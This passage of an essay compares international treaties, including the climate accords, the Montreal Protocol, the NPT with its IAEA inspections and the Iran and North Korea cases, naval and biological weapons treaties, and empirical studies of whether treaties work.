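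Leaving the convention may make it harder for the United States to return to the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and Presidents Obama and Biden relied on that approval to join Paris without another vote, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American politicians at the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, promised that their country would return to Paris.

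Countries at the summit did not agree on its main text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a proposed pact that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries backed a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035.

### The case for Paris

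Nearly every other country has stayed in the Paris Agreement. André Corrêa do Lago, the president of the previous summit, pointed out that no country had followed the United States out of either treaty, as Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) reports. This is some evidence that governments value the agreement, but staying in requires little of them when each country sets its own target.

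The outlook has also improved since 2015, when projected warming was 3–3.5°C. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024. As clean energy becomes cheaper than coal, governments have reason to build it whatever other countries do.

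Paris probably contributed to this by making investors expect stricter climate policies, but it was not the only cause. Germany had subsidised solar power long before 2015, and Chinese factories were already making panels more cheaply. Technology could have kept improving under national policies alone. The fall in projected warming is therefore the most the agreement could have achieved, unless warming would otherwise have become worse than people expected in 2015.

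### Experiments with thresholds

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg have used laboratory games to study why governments agree on a climate goal and then do too little to meet it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they had students play for money in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pot, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pot. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

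When players know the threshold, they have good reason to cooperate. Suppose all ten give 15 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but brings the total down to 149 and loses €15. The game is then close to an assurance game.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the usual payment of €0.05 brings each player's gain to €0.20. The group gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the player who buys it gains only €0.20, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma again.

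The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, even when they were unsure how large it would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. If the range is ten chips wide, another chip reduces the risk by a tenth and is worth over €1.50 to its buyer, but if it is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.80, less than its price. Cooperation nearly always failed when the range was wide but often succeeded when it was narrow. Scientists are unlikely to locate a climate threshold that precisely, so better forecasts alone may not be enough to secure cooperation.

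The pair also tested pledge and review shortly before the Paris conference. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game in which players facing an uncertain threshold agreed on a goal, made pledges and reviewed one another's promises. The review led them to set higher goals and pledge more, but they contributed hardly any more than players who had no review. Review may be more effective between governments, which have longer to build a reputation than players in a laboratory. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads a climate think tank, argued that it was too early to call the Paris Agreement a failure, because countries were only beginning to report on their progress.

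In another experiment, *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game, in which players gain by contributing once enough others do. Players sustained contributions more reliably in the tipping game. The Montreal Protocol created such a game by restricting trade, but creating one for climate change is difficult.

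The political scientist Jessica Green thinks that the main obstacle is the fossil fuel industry's power over governments, and that this research misses it. Companies that expect to lose from climate policy will fight it even where their country would gain. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that doubts that other countries will act is easier to lobby. The Montreal Protocol also changed what companies wanted. Stephen Andersen, who worked on it at the EPA, recalls that industry opposed the treaty until it was signed and then quickly found more alternatives than it had admitted to having.

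### Climate clubs and the carbon border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would adopt a minimum carbon price and impose a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon their production released. The tariff would give countries a reason to join. In his model, which divided the world into 15 regions, no significant climate coalition was stable without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 per ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff left many outside.

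The threat is credible in the model because large importers gain from the tariff, which pushes down the prices they pay foreign suppliers. But Nordhaus acknowledged that governments would have to change world trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. Barrett, who also expects retaliation, prefers to divide the problem into separate agreements on particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. He is not convinced that these agreements would be enough to meet the Paris goals.

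The European Union has introduced a narrower measure, a carbon border charge on a few products, including steel, cement and aluminium. Since January 2026, importers have owed an amount based on the price that European producers pay for emissions, less any carbon price the exporter has paid at home. The charge is meant to stop production from moving abroad, and it does not punish a country for staying out of a treaty. It also doesn't cover goods that a country uses itself or sells elsewhere, so a steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and the rest to other customers.

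Importers cannot buy the certificates needed to pay the charge until February 2027, so there is no good evidence yet of its effect on emissions. Some governments have already responded. Turkey, which depends heavily on European customers, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly to keep the revenue at home. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, though it also had domestic reasons. India calls the charge unfair to developing countries, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

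## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is narrow, like the ozone and climate treaties, but it deals with security rather than pollution. It can therefore help show whether the League failed because of its design or its subject. The NPT relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some proposals for governing AI take as a model.

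### The Baruch Plan

The first plan to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than the treaty. In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone would not work, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a government would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose.

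Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June. He added provisions that violators must be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and then agree on controls, and it insisted on keeping the veto.

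Each side's proposal required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union stop its own work and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet proposal would have made the United States disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Better sequencing might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and probably would not have abandoned it on any terms.

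### The bargain of 1968

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on a treaty, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from others, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Argentina's diplomats called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

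The treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. In 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The NPT requires much less of its members than the League's Covenant did, since they do not have to defend anyone or stop trading with an aggressor. Many also face something close to an assurance game, because a country may be content without a bomb as long as its rival has none. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities and joined the NPT later that decade. Inspections do less to restrain a government that wants a bomb regardless of what its neighbours do.

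### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for a bomb. The other material used for bombs is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be separated from it in a chemical plant.

Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,012 kg, either someone took some of the uranium or the measurements were slightly wrong.

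The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or enough for ten bombs. Accounting is therefore more reliable at a small reactor than at a large plant, where inspectors depend more on cameras and seals.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq had been a party to the treaty since its early days, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to CSIS, and arms control experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from its first test. Most of the highly enriched uranium was foreign research reactor fuel that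 the IAEA already knew about. Its regular inspections had missed the plants where Iraq was trying to enrich its own uranium, and Iraq's plan to turn the fuel into a bomb.

The IAEA had been checking whether countries' declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. Between 1991 and 1993, its board affirmed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate agreement that each country can choose to accept, governments have to report on activities such as uranium mining and making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material. By 2021, 133 countries had concluded such an agreement.

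Finding hidden plants is still difficult. The IAEA largely missed a reactor that Syria was building at Al-Kibar until Israel bombed it in 2007.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now:

| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
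| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised; joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised; joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

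South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Dozens of other countries could build a bomb but have not. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but his figure is a weak benchmark for the treaty because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger.

### Restraint or self-selection?

No country has produced a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty and under IAEA inspection. This could mean that the treaty restrained its members, or that countries joined because they did not want the bomb. Even a treaty that had no effect could look highly effective. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and that the other 80 join along with four of the 20. About 5% of members would then seek a bomb, compared with all of the outsiders.

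CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Some governments in the treaty had no interest in a bomb, others joined under pressure, and others inherited the commitment from leaders whose views they did not share. Researchers cannot easily tell these governments apart, because one that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Researchers also have few cases to study, so reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change a result.

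In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for self-selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. Members had an estimated 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, 83% lower than the 6.65% for non-members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. Unmeasured differences between the countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but governments' concealed ambitions could be such a difference.

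### Allies, sanctions and suppliers

The United States promised to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for a bomb and gave Washington influence over them. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) attributes much of the nuclear restraint to American pressure. Miller argues that since Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depend on the United States have avoided starting weapons programmes, and only isolated governments have gone ahead. Sanctions appear ineffective because the governments that fear them seldom provoke them.

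Taiwan's case supports his emphasis on American pressure. It ratified the NPT in 1970 but kept working towards a bomb until the United States forced it to stop in 1988.

The political scientist Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, he argues that if Washington had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, Moscow would have done the same for its own. Neither would have gained much advantage, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so they did better by opposing nuclear weapons for everyone else. Kennedy worried, for example, that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to seek Soviet help with a bomb. On this account, cooperation depended less on the treaty's many members than on two states that could each undo the other's efforts.

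The Cold War bargain cannot explain why Argentina, Brazil, France and China joined the NPT after the Cold War ended. Exporters had also made nuclear technology harder to obtain. After India's 1974 test, they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. In 1992 the group agreed that non-nuclear states could buy reactors and fuel only if they accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, this rule put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. But in 2008 the suppliers weakened the rule by exempting India at the request of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India.

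The treaty's effects are hard to separate from these influences. Governments needed evidence from inspections to decide whom to pressure, and suppliers required buyers to accept inspections as a condition of trade. The NPT probably made secret programmes slower and riskier for countries that were undecided or had much to lose. Its record weakens the claim that security treaties are bound to fail, although powerful states that wanted the treaty to succeed contributed much to that record.

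### North Korea leaves

The NPT itself contains no penalties. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions. Governments can also act on their own.

In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

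The Security Council did not punish North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty and imposed broad sanctions only after its first nuclear test. Inspectors had detected the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration a decade before the withdrawal. But the United States had little trade with North Korea to cut off, China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and an attack would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the UN's sanctions on North Korea.

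### Iran stays in and shuts the inspectors out

Iran has remained a member, but its enrichment programme has been in dispute since an exile group revealed a secret plant in 2002. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%.

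In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing nuclear sites. European governments brought back the UN sanctions that September, but Russia and China rejected the move. American and Israeli strikes began a second war on 28 February 2026.

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the first attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then, they have visited some undamaged sites but have not returned to the bombed ones at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran's foreign ministry reported visits in November 2025, including to the Tehran Research Reactor (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ядерные объекты Ирана посетили инспекторы МАГАТЭ*), and inspectors went to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026.

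The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons at 25 kg each if Iran enriched it further. The agency has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about shortly before the 2025 war, and does not know the plant's exact location, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

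In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material from peaceful use. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)).

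The IAEA has seen no sign of Iran repairing the damaged facilities, which supporters of the strikes can cite in their defence. But the attacks also left the agency without knowledge of the uranium, which it could measure before the bombing. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. Even if the accusation is unfair, a government that expects inspections to lead to air strikes has less reason to permit them. Enforcing the rules by force can therefore undermine verification, especially when the states using force are not bound by the same rules.

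### The 2026 review conference

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty and adopt conclusions by consensus. On 22 May 2026, they failed to agree for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the deadlock mainly to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran, but Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Disputes over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East had blocked agreement in 2015, and disputes over a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation had blocked it in 2022.

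The negotiators had already weakened the text. They removed any mention of North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, and the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including a call for a successor to New START, which was the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals until it expired in February. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

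Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that review conferences should not be the main place to judge current crises, because a consensus process almost guarantees deadlock over them. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) also advises against focusing on regional disputes. Following this advice might produce an agreed text, but it would leave the most serious violations to the Security Council, which also deadlocks.

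A failed conference does not change anyone's legal obligations, and the next one will be in 2031. The larger danger is that non-nuclear states will lose faith in the bargain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected disarmament, they should not assume other states would keep their side. So far, only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty.

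## Comparing the cases with the wider record of treaties

States have cooperated on security for decades under the NPT, so the League's focus on security cannot by itself explain why it failed. The table compares the main cases on features that might explain their different results. Several entries are rough judgements.

| | League sanctions | UN Security Council | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto and Paris | NPT |
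|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of good | Peace; an oil embargo was close to weakest-link | Peace; one strong state can sometimes supply it | Aggregate effort | Aggregate effort | Mutual restraint |
| Decisive actors | Britain, France and the absent United States | Five permanent members | United States and European Community, later China and India | A few large emitters, including China and the United States | United States and Soviet Union |
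| Leader's gain from acting alone | Small, with a risk of war | Large over Kuwait, usually small | About $65 per dollar spent | Almost none for the United States under Kyoto | Limited, since the other superpower could undo it |
| Cost and substitutes | Lost trade and a lost partner; no substitute | Troops and money; no substitute | Low cost; substitutes soon became cheaper | High cost, falling as clean energy becomes cheaper | Giving up a powerful weapon; an alliance can replace it |
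| Ease of verification | Easy, since the invasions were open | Easy for invasions | Fairly easy, with air measurements as a check | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones |
| Who pays for enforcement | States imposing sanctions | Volunteers, mainly the United States | Mostly outsiders, who lose trade | Almost nobody, since penalties are weak or absent | Mainly the United States |
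| Payments to reluctant states | None of importance | Reimbursement for peacekeeping troops | A fund for the extra cost of complying | Project credits and climate finance | Help with civilian nuclear technology |
| Cost of leaving | Low | A permanent member would give up its veto | Loss of trade in controlled goods | Low | Suspicion and possible sanctions |
| Result | Failed to stop Japan or Italy | Reversed two invasions; peacekeeping reduced some civil wars | Nearly complete phase-out | Little effect from Kyoto; Paris pledges fall short | Nine nuclear-armed states |

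The Montreal Protocol had an advantage in almost every row of the table and the League had very few, so comparing the two cannot show which advantages mattered. Treaties that had some of these advantages but not others are more informative.

### Kellogg–Briand, Washington and the ban on biological weapons

The Kellogg–Briand Pact consisted of little more than a promise to renounce war and settle disputes peacefully. It had no council, inspectors or penalties. Fifteen states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed it in Paris in August 1928, and more than sixty eventually joined. The US Senate, which had refused to approve the Covenant, approved the Pact by 85 votes to 1. Within a month, Congress also authorised fifteen new cruisers. Japan occupied Manchuria just over two years after the Pact took effect.

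The Pact still had some influence. The United States cited it in 1932 when refusing to recognise Japan's conquest, and prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on it to charge German leaders with waging aggressive war. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that outlawing war eventually made conquest much rarer. Conquest did become rarer after 1945, but nuclear weapons, new alliances and the UN Charter arrived at about the same time.

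The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had far fewer parties and required much more of them. It limited the battleship fleets of the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each, Japan's to 315,000, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 each. The five powers scrapped dozens of battleships, some of them unfinished, and agreed to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States and Britain tried to reassure Japan by promising not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

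The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but a government could hardly hide a battleship, which took years to build in a large shipyard. If one navy broke the limits, the others could start building again, which would also help protect them against the cheat. It was easier to cheat on a ship's weight. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and that one Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. They also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which weighed almost twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had expired. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in building them until they agreed on further limits in London in 1930.

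The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, which the United States had already renounced in 1969. The convention does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped to negotiate the ban and then secretly expanded its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

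In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not inspect the site. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they would have been hard to design, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Negotiators worked on an inspection agreement until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

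### Testing the four explanations

Narrow scope alone does not explain success. The Montreal Protocol, Kyoto, the NPT, the Washington treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention were all narrow, but their results range from a nearly complete phase-out under Montreal to a large secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Broad institutions have also succeeded at particular tasks, as WHO did with smallpox. The Kellogg–Briand Pact shows that a short text can cover an enormous subject.

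A narrow scope probably helps by making other measures practical. Customs officers can look for a few chemicals, and foreign navies can count battleships, but a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would cover most of the world economy. A treaty can be too narrow, however, as when the limit on battleships shifted competition to cruisers.

The explanation that ozone was an easier problem has better support. Ozone and the climate both depend on total emissions, but the United States expected to gain a lot from acting alone on ozone and to lose from Kyoto. However, the Montreal and Kyoto protocols also differed in their trade rules and payments, and these differences are connected to the expected gains and losses. A government that expects to lose from a treaty is unlikely to accept trade penalties that would force it to join.

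Comparisons within one treaty avoid part of this difficulty because the institution stays the same. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments eliminated CFCs quickly but gave farmers years of exemptions for methyl bromide, which was harder to replace. That difference supports the easier-problem explanation. South Korea's decision to join is evidence that enforcement also mattered, since the threat to its electronics exports made staying out more expensive without making CFCs easier to replace.

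The League's penalties were more demanding on paper than the Montreal Protocol's, but members would have had to lose trade and perhaps fight a war to apply them. Penalties are more credible when the state imposing them gains from doing so. Under the Washington treaty, a state that responded to cheating by building new ships also protected itself, and members of the Montreal Protocol that applied its penalties kept polluting industries from moving abroad. Enforcement matters most when a state would profit from staying outside a treaty or cheating. The smallpox campaign needed no penalties because even the last countries to eliminate the disease usually gained from doing so.

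Great-power interest explains why the Security Council reversed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait but could not act against Russia over Ukraine. It also fits the superpowers' cooperation against proliferation. But a government's support for a treaty is weak evidence that it intends to comply. The Soviet Union, for example, supported the ban on biological weapons and then violated it. Even sincere support from a great power may not be enough for success. The United States strongly supported malaria eradication, which failed. It also wanted to protect the ozone layer, but that alone did not bring India into the Montreal Protocol.

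This explanation also overlaps with the idea that ozone was an easy problem, because it was easy partly since the largest user of CFCs expected to gain so much from cutting them. The interests of the leading states and the cost of substitutes seem to best explain whether a serious treaty gets started. Trade restrictions, payments and inspections help to explain whether it extends to states that gain less from it.

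### What high compliance can hide

Downs and colleagues warn against treating compliance as proof that a treaty works. They imagine a school official who finds that orchestras that rehearse less play no more wrong notes at concerts, and who concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. She has not noticed that those orchestras chose easier music. Governments also choose which promises to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

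A model of two countries that lower their tariffs shows why agreements that require larger changes need stronger penalties. Without an agreement, each country charges a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation. If one country cheats, the other suspends the agreement. With an interest rate of 5%, a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Longer suspensions can support larger cuts, but even a permanent one cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the assumed costs and benefits, but the link between larger cuts and stronger penalties is more general.

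The paper cites American arms agreements since 1945 as evidence. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at the existing level. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have required some cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. States could comply with such limits without changing their plans much. The START treaty of 1991 made deeper cuts, of about 30% in missiles and bombers and 40% in warheads. But the Soviet system was collapsing, so Cold War plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without START.

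Trade is a better test, because governments made the rules more demanding over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing party could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. Governments deepened the rules when they created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, and they also made approval of rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The system still depended on the great powers. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. As a result, a government that loses a case can often avoid a binding result by appealing.

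Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the leading members of what the paper calls the managerial school, argue instead that governments usually break treaties because the rules are unclear, because they lack the money or skills to comply, or because economic and social conditions change. In their view, punishment doesn't solve those problems, and it is expensive, falls mainly on weak states and may provoke retaliation that does more damage than the original breach. They recommend settling disputes, giving technical and financial help, and publishing information about what each state is doing. They say the likelihood of being exposed can deter even deliberate cheating, because it reduces what a state can expect to gain.

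The Montreal Protocol's treatment of Russia supports much of the managerial account. Russia admitted that it could not meet its deadline, and funding helped to close its factories. Exposure also seems to have reduced illegal CFC-11 production in China. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the account badly, since Soviet leaders understood the rule, had the means to obey it and chose to break it.

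Efforts to limit oil pollution from tankers, which both schools claim as evidence, suggest that the two approaches can work together. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but ships discharged at least three times the legal limit and sometimes thirty times. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. This transparency exposed violations, detention made them unprofitable, and compliance became almost perfect.

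Downs and colleagues probably went too far in calling the Montreal Protocol shallow. They relied on early studies, mainly of cuts made before the treaty brought in India and China and began paying for factory closures. Their main point still holds, because compliance with the original 50% cut could not have shown how much of that cut the treaty caused.

### What the large studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with one of the researchers, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently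 had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security.

They also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This finding supports Downs and his co-authors more than the Chayeses, although states may be more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to obey.

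Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that a country can answer a partner's new trade barrier with one of its own. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* describes how the WTO relies on this reciprocity. Countries have no comparable way to respond when another government mistreats its own citizens.

The headline finding calls for some caution. To compare studies of very different outcomes, the researchers converted the results into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A two-point improvement with a standard error of half a point scores 4, whereas a twenty-point improvement with a standard error of ten scores only 2. A high score therefore indicates a clear effect, but that effect may be small. The absence of a significant effect also doesn't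 prove that a treaty did nothing. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some treaties may lack enough rigorous studies.

Some individual results are hard to interpret. The researchers linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and GATT membership to less. Almost every country has ratified the convention, so researchers have few countries outside it for comparison and may confuse its effects with other changes over time.

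The GATT result may have a similar problem. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, added GATT or WTO membership to 94 statistical analyses from 16 earlier studies of subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. They found an apparently significant effect in 34% of cases, when chance alone should have produced one in about 10%. Membership of a treaty on endangered species gave similarly suspicious results, including an apparent 8% fall in infant mortality.

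The likely cause is self-selection, which also complicates studies of the NPT. It casts more doubt on claims that trade agreements reduce child labour than on the evidence that they increase trade. Self-selection usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, so it is not an easy reason to dismiss the weak results for environmental or security treaties.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also appeared to do better. This may be because large groups weaken a text to get everyone's agreement, or because small groups consist of governments that already want the same thing. Effects looked larger when researchers measured them from signature instead of ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations themselves may change governments' behaviour. Governments may also begin changing policy before a treaty binds them, as some did with CFCs, or sign because they have already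 decided to change.

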